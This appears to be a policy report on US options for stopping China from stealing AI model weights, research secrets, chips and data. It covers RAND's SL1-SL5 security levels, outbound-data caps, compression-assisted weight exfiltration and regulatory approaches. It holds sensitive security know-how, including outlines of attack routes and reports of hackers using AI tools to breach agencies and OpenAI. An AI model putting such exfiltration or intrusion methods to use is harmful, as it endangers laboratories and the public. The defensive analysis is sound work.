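# US policy options for limiting AI-related theft, espionage and data exposure to China

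## What China can take from American AI, and by which routes

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), with American companies narrowly ahead. The gap is about seven months, according to *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), which uses figures from the research group Epoch AI. The paper is testimony to Congress from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Since 2022, successive US administrations have tried to protect the lead, chiefly by restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. Congress and federal agencies have since taken up a much wider set of measures, from security standards for AI laboratories to limits on Chinese apps.

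An "AI-enabled" threat from China may mean the theft of AI itself, either an American model or the means of building one. It may also mean the use of AI to steal, spy or make sense of data about Americans. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony from a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes the two. The difference matters for policy because hackers can run an AI campaign without stealing an American model, by using a Chinese one or an ordinary account with an American provider. In April 2026 Lohn thought the danger that AI would greatly boost Chinese hacking was still more hypothetical than real. On 4 December the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several federal agencies, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks, according to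 a Reuters account in AsiaOne (*China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026).

Each problem worsens the other. A stolen model could make a better hacking tool, and a stolen database is more useful to a government with AI that can search it.

### Five things at stake

RAND, a research institute with long ties to US national security work, defines model weights as the learnable parameters, or numbers set in training, that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. A thief also avoids the cost of development, which runs to hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The main route is a criminal break-in, either over the network or with an insider's help. China can also legally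 download the weights that companies publish, and nobody can recall these open-weight models after their release.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. Mahmood's examples include model architectures, training methods and ways of processing data. Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief one finished model that works at once, stolen insights take engineers and chips to put to use, but they can improve every later model. They are also harder to protect, because many researchers, engineers and support staff need them for daily work.

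Insights reach China mostly through people. An employee who copies confidential files for a Chinese company commits a crime, and a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of doing this in January 2026. Changing jobs and taking along only general skill and experience is usually not a crime, and a laboratory that publishes a paper makes its ideas available to anyone. In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a study for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Tromblay (2025) accepted that the movement of talent is legitimate and even good for innovation, but objected that Chinese recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program, launched in 2008, have drawn some scientists and engineers into theft.

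Chips and compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models, differ from other assets in that the American seller usually gets paid. The United States instead loses the advantage of having more compute than China. Much of the trade is legal, though smuggling chips past the controls is a crime. In April 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that Chinese firms could lawfully buy advanced chips just below the control threshold or apply for licences for Nvidia's older H200. It also found no rule against their renting barred chips in foreign data centres. But since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

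A rival can query a model in bulk through its API, the interface that customers use, and train its own model on the outputs. This practice, called distillation, copies some of the model's abilities without access to its weights. American providers' terms of service forbid competitors from doing this, so it is at least a breach of contract, and using false accounts adds deception. Whether it is also a crime is unsettled. Lohn told Congress's US-China commission that he could not be certain that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act or the economic-espionage provisions of federal law prohibit it. The House Select Committee wants prosecutors to pursue distillation as industrial espionage, but it conceded that it was using "steal" in a broad strategic sense and that some of the conduct exploits gaps in existing law.

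Personal data can reach China by more routes than any other asset. Hackers have stolen it in bulk, and Lohn's examples are the US government's personnel records and the Equifax file on about half of all Americans. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal data about people who are not their customers, have long sold much of the same kind of information. Buying it was generally legal until a 2024 statute and a Justice Department rule in effect since April 2025 restricted some sales to Chinese buyers. Other data comes from products that people choose to use, including apps, cars and drones. Lohn also pointed to a newer source, the verbatim archives of conversations that some users of AI assistants now keep so that the assistant can draw on them. These can hold things that a person would otherwise tell only a spouse or a therapist.

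### The legal tools that recur

Trade-secret law covers both insights and unpublished weights. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 10 years, or 15 if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. A company can also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. For information to qualify, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others do not know it. A published method therefore gets no protection, and a careless laboratory may get little. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also makes it a crime to break into a laboratory's computers. All these laws operate after the loss and against people whom American courts can reach, so an indictment does little to a defendant who stays in China. In 2014 the United States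 brought its first charges against Chinese military hackers, five officers of a unit that had targeted companies such as Westinghouse and Alcoa.

Export licensing applies before a transfer takes place. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. BIS reviews applications under a stated policy, which often matters more than the formal rule. In January 2026, for example, BIS kept the licence requirement for H200 sales to China but replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, which opened the way to large lawful sales. The controls cover technology as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" and may also need a licence. The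 controls generally do not cover published information.

The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled American goods or technology without a licence. BIS added the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in January 2025, and the House Select Committee has urged it to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A listing restricts what Americans may send to a company but not their use of its products, so adding DeepSeek would not by itself ban its app. Because the list identifies companies by name, a buyer can try to get round it with a shell company.

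The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the President broader powers to block property or prohibit transactions after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Presidents have used it as a basis for restricting data sales and foreign technology in American networks. Its reach over software and media is limited because Congress exempted the exchange of "informational materials" such as films and publications.

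### When one route closes

These assets can partly substitute for one another. A developer short of chips can compensate in part with better algorithms or by training on a rival's outputs. A developer with stolen weights skips the training run but still needs chips to run the model. Closing one route therefore makes the others more valuable.

The House Select Committee argued that Chinese firms turn to evasion and unauthorized access where American law restricts them, and it organised its report around this idea, with one part on what China can buy and another on what it "must steal". ByteDance reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 of the best chips in Malaysia after the United States barred them from China, and Chinese users went through proxies and resellers after American laboratories tightened their checks on accounts. The pattern is plausible and the examples are real enough, but the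 committee did not measure how much activity the restrictions displaced. Some of it would probably have happened anyway, since a company with customers across Asia has ordinary reasons to rent data centres there.

Withholding a model can also give China a reason to steal it. Lohn gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company had not made generally available when he testified. He argued that China has to steal such a model if it wants to know what the model can do. He also said that American policies that repelled foreign talent had helped China's own recruitment drive.

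Displacement is not total, however. In 2019 Washington secured Dutch help in denying China the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on chips. Chinese chipmakers had no other supplier. According to the committee, the ban has held, and China still could not make 5-nanometre chips at scale in April 2026. The value of most other measures depends on how much slower, more expensive or worse the next-best route is, so a control can be worth having even if every buyer eventually finds a way round it.

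### What the evidence supports

Chip smuggling is the best documented of these losses, because prosecutors have to set out shipments and payments in court, and at least one defendant has pleaded guilty. The evidence for theft of AI trade secrets comes from fewer cases, but the Google conviction is strong evidence. The main evidence of distillation comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They are the best available sources because they can see the traffic on their own systems, but they also compete with the firms they accuse. The big breaches of personal data are well established, but it is much less clear how far China has used AI to exploit the stolen data.

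Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways, including by getting into Microsoft's email systems. Mahmood, however, told Congress that insiders believe state adversaries regularly steal frontier weights, citing an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. This claim reflects what some people in the industry believe and comes without a documented case.

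Later reports point to weak security at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a September 2026 security test, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's systems and reached private code, which is distinct from model weights, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). On 4 December the Financial Times reported on security reviews of both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the findings, which put both at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop a government's skilled hackers. According to AsiaOne, Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems.

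As of 5 December 2026, there still appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of model weights. This is only somewhat reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed. A company that discovers one has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a government may have intelligence reasons. The steady lag of Chinese models behind American ones is weak evidence that no stolen frontier model is in commercial use, but it isn't evidence against covert use by an intelligence service.

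Beijing denies accusations of wide-ranging cyberespionage by Western officials and security companies. In 2015 President Obama announced an agreement with Xi Jinping that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye later reported that break-ins by China-backed groups had fallen from 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by mid-2016. Tromblay calls the agreement naive and quotes Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, who warned about such counts that "absence of evidence is not the same thing as evidence of absence". Later American indictments alleged that Chinese state security had continued hacking through 2018.

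### The $600 billion figure

American officials often say that Chinese intellectual-property theft costs up to $600 billion a year. The figure comes from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private bipartisan group, which in 2017 estimated the annual cost to the US economy at between $225 billion and $600 billion. Trade-secret theft made up most of the estimate, at between $180 billion and $540 billion. Counterfeit and pirated goods added roughly $29 billion to $41 billion, assuming that a fifth of them displaced a genuine sale, and pirated software added about $18 billion.

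Nobody had counted those trade-secret losses. The commission estimated them by applying a range of 1 to 3 per cent of gross domestic product to an $18 trillion economy. The range came from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and the Center for Responsible Enterprise and Trade, which based it largely on comparisons with other illicit activities, such as fraud, corruption and tax evasion. The top of this assumed range gives $540 billion, nine-tenths of the $600 billion.

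The total also covers thieves from every country. The commission's first report, in 2013, attributed between 50 and 80 per cent of the problem to China, so even by the commission's own estimate the full sum is too high for China alone. The figure is even weaker as evidence about AI, because it predates the current generation of models and has no separate entry for AI. The calculation would have produced the same total if nobody had ever stolen an AI company's files.

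## Security measures that protect model weights and research secrets

Proposals for tighter security at AI laboratories usually refer to the five-level scale that RAND (2024) introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker a laboratory can probably keep out, regardless of the measures it uses. At SL3, for instance, it can probably keep out a criminal hacking syndicate. RAND also listed the measures it estimated were the minimum needed to reach each level, but warned against treating them as a compliance standard.

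RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 ways to gain access to model weights. Some are mundane, such as cracking passwords or attacking outdated software. Others require an intelligence service, such as placing an agent on the staff or reading the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off. The experts rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and RAND generally put a countermeasure in the lowest security level whose attackers could use the method it counters. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for state agencies. A company that is well protected against criminals can therefore still have no defence against some of the methods a state would try.

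These ratings are expert judgements, and they are less certain for the most capable attackers. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but differed about states, whose operations rarely become public. RAND thought the ratings might understate the danger, because many of the national-security experts said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

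### The five levels

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, restate the resources that define each class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
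| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years of work, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

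SL1 consists of ordinary good practices, including multifactor authentication, regular software updates, access logs and basic staff training. RAND advised companies at this stage to buy standard security products, because in-house ones are more likely to add weaknesses than remove them.

Most of SL2 means applying the same measures everywhere. The company keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, tracks every copy, and has outsiders test its defences. SL2 does not cover insiders, though RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

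At SL3, the company has to assume that an attacker may already be inside, either as an employee or with access stolen from one. It reduces the number of people who can access the weights and has them work through software that makes copying difficult. It requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. The company also monitors for unusual behaviour, plants decoys and hires an elite team to test its defences by attacking them. RAND called for two independent layers of security at SL3, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

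SL4 is meant to defend against state attackers, who may have a stock of software flaws unknown to vendors. Software controls are no longer enough at critical points, so hardware has to enforce the rules, including a limit on how fast data can leave. Guards keep personal devices away from the machines, and the company vets its investors and maintains four independent layers of security. RAND expected SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3.

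Under SL5, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. Every visitor is supervised, key hardware is mathematically proven correct, and software comes only from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier. The protection should match what the government requires for its most sensitive Top Secret material. RAND called for eight independent layers of security and said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible because some of the equipment it needs did not exist.

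The security levels are cumulative, and strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A laboratory with excellent network security can still have its weights stolen if it leaves a forgotten copy on a less secure server.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about which measures matter most, but they overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, which processes the weights inside a protected area of hardware so that someone who has taken over the rest of the server cannot read them. The technique was not ready for production use in mid-2024. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists to rank possible projects. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories,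 and they disclosed that some of the recommendations could bring it business. Irregular has also published a white paper with Anthropic on confidential computing for systems that run models.

### How an outbound-data limit works

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes them much harder than a document to smuggle out over a network. A laboratory can exploit this by capping how much data can leave the machines holding the weights.

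If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and outbound data is capped at 1 gigabyte a day, an intruder who used the entire allowance every day would need 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to get the weights out. The laboratory would have that long to notice, and the model would probably be obsolete by the end.

Compression makes the transfer much faster. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank an open-weight model about 16-fold with little loss of ability. At that ratio the terabyte becomes 62.5 gigabytes, which would take about 63 days to transfer out under the same cap. The ratio is a rough guide for frontier models, because they measured it on a far smaller model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

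A defender should therefore base the cap on the smallest size at which the model is still useful, not on its file size. In this example, the laboratory would have to lower the cap to 62.5 megabytes a day to restore the 1,000 days. It should also count outgoing data over weeks, because small daily leaks may add up. Even 63 days is useful if somebody is monitoring the outgoing data. Brown and colleagues tried several defences in the model itself and favoured forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that help an owner trace a stolen copy. These are effective and require few resources, but they help only after the theft.

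How practical such a cap is depends on what the machines are used for. Brown and colleagues assumed that an average user draws ten pages of text a day from a model, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, one gigabyte would serve some 33,000 people for a day, and 62.5 megabytes about 2,000. Those amounts might be enough for a research group or a government office, but they are far too little for a public chatbot. This may explain part of the "heated debate" that RAND reported in 2024, when some experts called output limits an incredibly useful tool that need not hamper legitimate users and others called them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

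### The SL5 Standard

RAND's list for SL5 was an outline, and a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force has since tried to turn it into specifications that engineers could build from. The group formed in March 2025 and has about 100 technical members, including security engineers from frontier laboratories. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), contains 43 controls, or individual security requirements, in 10 families such as access control, physical protection and supply-chain risk. It supplements the catalogue of controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes and that many high-security organisations use.

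The main user they had in mind was a laboratory whose models do much of its research. They argued that a model would then be worth more to its owner as a researcher than as a product, so the owner could keep it off the internet. Doing that today would hurt the owner's business.

The design puts one protected network inside another. Staff and AI systems do their research on the outer network, which has no link to the internet. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the machines that run them. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Anything too big for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, so programmers cannot experiment interactively there. Models that write and run their own experiments do so in confined machines on the outer network.

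The buildings would follow an adapted version of the rules for the secure rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets, with shielded walls, no wireless devices and normally no windows. Nobody could be inside the buildings alone.

Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to have SL5 as an option by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to, so they started with items that take years. A shielded data centre, unlike a change to password rules, can't be put in place in six months. Manufacturers also settle chips' security features years before a product ships, so a laboratory that wants better chips in 2029 has to press for them now. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the server's main processor for memory isolation, whereas the standard calls for the AI chip to protect itself. Commercial suppliers also do not design against physical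 attacks on the hardware.

The draft sets no figure for the outbound cap, which depends on the model's size and the attacker. The group was unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state. Without secure links, training one model across several sites might be infeasible. The group also considered detecting poisoned training data and other hostile inputs an unsolved research problem. Private companies may be unable to vet their staff well enough without government help. According to MATS, a research-training programme, Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories.

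Federal standards are less far along. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, treats frontier AI data centres as a distinct kind of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. In the summer of 2026, after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards, NIST released a first public draft of its own analysis of threats to AI data centres. The draft is far from a specification for SL5. It proposes basic security recommendations, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

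### A data centre that only runs finished models

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and constant changes to the code. Running a finished model, known as inference, is simpler and so easier to secure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) sets out a design for an SL5 facility that only runs inference.

The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, so that breaking into one does not give access to the others. Data diodes connect the parts. These devices physically allow data to pass in only one direction, so an intruder cannot reverse the flow by hacking them, as might be possible with a firewall. The rules for exchanging messages between parts are simple enough for engineers to verify formally, by proving mathematically that they work as intended. Every component, down to the circuits, has as few features as possible, because each extra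 feature gives attackers another target and engineers more to verify.

A facility like this would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside. RAND accepted that these constraints rule it out for most purposes and recommended the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. For those uses, it was much more confident than in 2024. It concluded that proven technology is enough to build such a centre today and urged interested parties to begin detailed design and prototypes.

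That would protect a model in military or intelligence use, but it would do little for copies that researchers are still training and modifying or that the public uses.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

None of these defences for weights would stop a researcher from describing a new training method in conversation. A cap on outbound data, for example, would not help, because a valuable idea may fit into a few sentences. Participants in a 2025 RAND workshop observed that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

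Ideas also exist in more places than weights do. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an algorithmic insight may exist at once in code, slides, chat messages and the heads of everyone who works with it. Some insights can be inferred from how a finished product behaves.

From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a Chinese developer that obtained a year's worth of American ideas, and had the engineers to use them, might gain as much as it would from nearly tripling its chips. However, many insights quickly lose their value because others discover them independently.

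Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked with 20 experts to extend the 2024 method from model weights to research secrets. They identified 44 ways to steal an insight, most of them carried over from the work on weights. The new ones include coaxing information out of an employee in conversation, recruiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts thought even amateurs could use several of the methods, including social engineering and exposed passwords, because these rely mainly on the defender's mistakes. A laboratory's own AI tools are also a growing concern, because a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show employees secret projects they have no permission to see.

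The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the same five classes of attacker and come on top of suitable protection for the weights. The main principle is compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets among groups so that no one person or computer holds them all. It tightens as the levels rise:

- ISL1 adds little to ordinary computer security.
- At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. This is an informal habit, backed by training and proper exit procedures for leavers.
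- ISL3 makes the compartments formal, with written access lists and sensitivity labels on documents. Researchers can no longer use their own devices for AI work, and the company runs a programme to detect insider threats.
- ISL4 separates compartments by encryption, so that even a planted agent with high privileges in one cannot read another. Staff face limits on travel and remote work, and may not use AI coding assistants that run on outside servers.
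- At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments. All work on the insights takes place at approved secure sites, and some staff might live there.

A laboratory can choose different security levels for different assets. For example, it might protect its weights at SL4 and its research ideas at ISL2 if it thought spies mainly wanted the weights.

The experts agreed on the need to compartmentalize information and on the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered these essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money, presumably because each group was thinking of the attacks it knew best.

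Compartments also have a drawback specific to research. Progress in AI often comes from combining ideas from different areas, which strict compartments prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights.

### Where the laboratories stand

Published assessments, including the RAND reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that became public in December 2026, put the leading American laboratories at around SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack essay from earlier in 2026, reached much the same conclusion about frontier companies in general. Neither the reviews nor the essay was based on a full internal inspection.

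The companies' own documents show some work towards SL4. According to the essay, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes a system that allows only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. The report also describes limits on outbound bandwidth, but the network enforces them, whereas SL4 requires hardware enforcement. Anthropic has also published a security roadmap, and the essay identifies a clear gap between the company's present position and where it wants to be in about a year. OpenAI has said less. Its Preparedness Framework promises extra security during development for models that reach, or that it expects to reach, its highest category of danger, but is vague about what that security would be.

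Several recent lapses had little to do with advanced attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that on the day Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, unauthorized users reached the model through access the company had given to an outside contractor. They were able to use the model, which is different from obtaining its weights. In March, a misconfigured content system had revealed information about Mythos before Anthropic intended, and the company had also accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application.

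RAND's 2024 list of attack routes includes both contractor access and faulty configuration, and a company should be dealing with them well before SL4. The incidents don't show how well Anthropic protects its weights, which a laboratory may guard far more closely than its website or source code. But they do suggest that expensive measures against states would be wasted at a company that still makes basic mistakes. RAND similarly recommended that organisations generally get the controls of one level working properly before investing in the next.

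The essay proposed starting with the models that companies use only internally. Some of these have no safeguards, and researchers have deliberately trained others to misbehave in order to study the results. Protecting a limited set of dangerous models against state attackers would be cheaper than raising the whole company to SL4, and it would show which measures staff can tolerate.

### What it would cost

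The best-known cost estimate for SL5 is "tens of billions" of dollars for full-scale facilities. It comes from Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Nevo, who also led the 2024 RAND study, envisaged a joint public-private project, with the government owning the buildings and vetted specialists operating them. The proposal doesn't break down the figure, which is therefore only an order of magnitude. The figure also appears to cover entire data centres, and a country already building AI data centres would pay part of that anyway. An estimate of the extra cost of security alone would be more useful.

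Nevo suggested beginning with a feasibility study and small pilots that run models but do not train them. The pilots could test the technology and house a model in an emergency if it turned out to be dangerous after training.

Slower research may be the greater burden for a laboratory. None of these works estimates the delay, but the rules show where it would occur. A researcher who now tests an idea on the real weights in minutes would first have to submit the code for testing and signature. If an SL5 system broke down, an engineer could not plug in an outside device to find the fault. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about access to the weights. Some insisted on limiting it to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Better software for working with the weights would ease the conflict by letting people use a model without being able to copy it.

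The lower levels are much cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to impose little burden and think that frontier companies could probably begin on ISL3 today. Participants in their workshop did not generally deny either the need for strong security or its cost. They disagreed over whether a particular company's secrets justify the expense. A company in a close race with American rivals may well decide that they do not, even if the country would be better off with those secrets protected.

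### Whether SL5 is attainable

Some experts RAND consulted in 2024 thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, while others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone. RAND took a position in between, defining an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

The case for pessimism is that organisations with far more experience of secrecy than any AI company have been breached. RAND cited severe breaches at American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. A state with a billion dollars and several years can also bypass technical defences by recruiting an employee or tampering with a supplier's product.

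Optimists argue that a weight file is unusually easy to defend because it is huge, few people need to read it directly, and the owner can decide exactly which machines may access it. Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the most capable states, but he thought a national effort could make this possible within two to three years. In August 2026, RAND claimed that an SL5 facility is possible with today's technology. That claim concerns a sealed centre for finished models, so it is less of a reversal of RAND's 2024 view than it appears. For a laboratory that is still training models, the open questions in the SL5 Standard remain, and SL5 looks unproven but not impossible. The evidence on both sides consists mostly of designs and expert opinion. Building a prototype and letting American intelligence agencies attack it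 would be a real test, and Nevo has proposed exercises of this kind every quarter.

Security below SL5 would still make theft harder. By RAND's definitions, a leading cyber power can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop, but only a handful of top-priority operations. An American laboratory at SL3 is exposed to both kinds. If the laboratory reached SL4, China would probably have to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal the weights, and might do so for the best American model.

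## Ways to make laboratories adopt stronger security

The main argument for government involvement is that strong security costs a laboratory money and slows its research, while much of the benefit goes to other people. A company whose model weights are stolen may lose some customers to a copycat, but it does not pay for the damage if a Chinese intelligence service uses the model to break into American hospitals or federal agencies.

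Suppose, for illustration, that a theft from an AI company would cost the company $1 billion and the rest of the country $9 billion, and that a $300 million security programme would cut the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. On average, the programme would save the company only $100 million, making it a bad investment for the company, but it would save the country as a whole $1 billion, more than three times its price.

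Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) noted in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that competing laboratories may see security as slowing development, and may invest less in it if they think their rivals are also investing less. A rule that applied to every American laboratory would ease this worry. But it would not bind Chinese developers, so if it slowed the whole American industry, it could shrink the lead it was meant to protect.

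The counter-argument is that laboratories already have a strong motive to protect their models and research, which are their most valuable property. They also have money and technical staff, and several have published security frameworks that promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. These are good reasons to expect decent protection against criminals and commercial rivals, but weaker reasons to expect protection against spies, because an agency that quietly uses a stolen model for hacking takes no customers from its owner.

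The recent reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 fit that pattern, but a simpler possible explanation is that SL4 is difficult and takes years to reach. The published frameworks are voluntary and draw on different technical standards, so they are hard to compare.

### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, health care and payment cards, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They then sketched four approaches for AI:

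| Approach | Who sets the rules | How compliance is checked | Penalty | Security | Compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A Commerce Department body, under a new law | Audits, inspections, government test attacks, incident reports | Fines, suspended operations, public disclosure | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | The White House budget office and the federal procurement agency | Outside audits, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Loss of authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
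| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Outside audits, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Each company | No common check | None | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the judgements of Mitch and colleagues. The researchers could not say which kind of regime works best because there was too little public data on how secure the regulated companies actually are. Few of their interviewees worked at AI laboratories at the time.

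Under the government-enforced version, CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would become a regulator. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit a plan for keeping out state attackers, and government hackers would test it. A laboratory that failed might get 30 days to fix a critical fault or 90 days for a moderate one. After that, fines would start at $100,000 for late paperwork and $10 million for systemic failures, with perhaps another $5 million for each day the problem continued. Total fines might be capped at around 2 per cent of annual revenue. For repeated or severe violations, the regulator could halt the training or release of a frontier model.

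Making stronger security a condition of authorization for federal use is less coercive than requiring it of every laboratory, because a company can avoid the rules by not selling to the government. That also limits what the government can demand. If compliance costs more than federal contracts are worth, a laboratory can give up the contracts and leave its model weights as poorly protected as before.

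The people who write an industry scheme know how laboratories work, but the scheme may be unable to discipline its members. The American electricity industry set up a voluntary reliability body after a 1965 blackout that cut off more than 30 million people. Some utilities did not fully follow its standards, and the body asked Congress for legal powers. Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

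Mitch and colleagues did not recommend one approach over the others. They thought the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers believe frontier AI is and how much they trust market incentives.

### What happened with chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards are an example of government-enforced security standards. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and an owner has too little reason to pay for protecting all of them. The standards required any site that held more than a set quantity of certain chemicals to assess its weaknesses and write a security plan. The government set 18 goals, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and let each site decide how to meet them. Inspectors reviewed the plans and helped improve them.

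This flexibility was sensible. Requiring every site to have a perimeter fence, for example, makes little sense for a university laboratory on an open campus, where locks on one building would do more good.

However, an independent review of the programme found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for the sites in more than a decade, and some operators said the guidance no longer applied to them. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the government could no longer enforce the standards.

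Rules also achieve little if nobody checks compliance. The Pentagon at first let its contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found contractors without multifactor authentication, an SL1 measure on RAND's scale. Many contractors now need an independent assessment. In health care, the government at one point had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. Checking compliance would be much easier for an AI regulator, because it would oversee only a handful of frontier developers and could inspect each in person.

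### The Pentagon's power as a customer

The strongest federal provision already enacted, Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, resembles RAND's authorization approach. It became law on 18 December 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Secretary of Defense must develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires, then change the procurement rules to require contractors to follow it. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

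The section covers model weights, source code and details of the methods used to build a system. It also directs the department to build on its existing certification scheme for contractors, which moved from self-certification to outside assessment.

The section's main weakness is that its duty applies only to systems the Pentagon acquires and their components. A laboratory may use its most advanced model only for its own research, and the section appears not to cover such a model unless it was used to build something the Pentagon bought.

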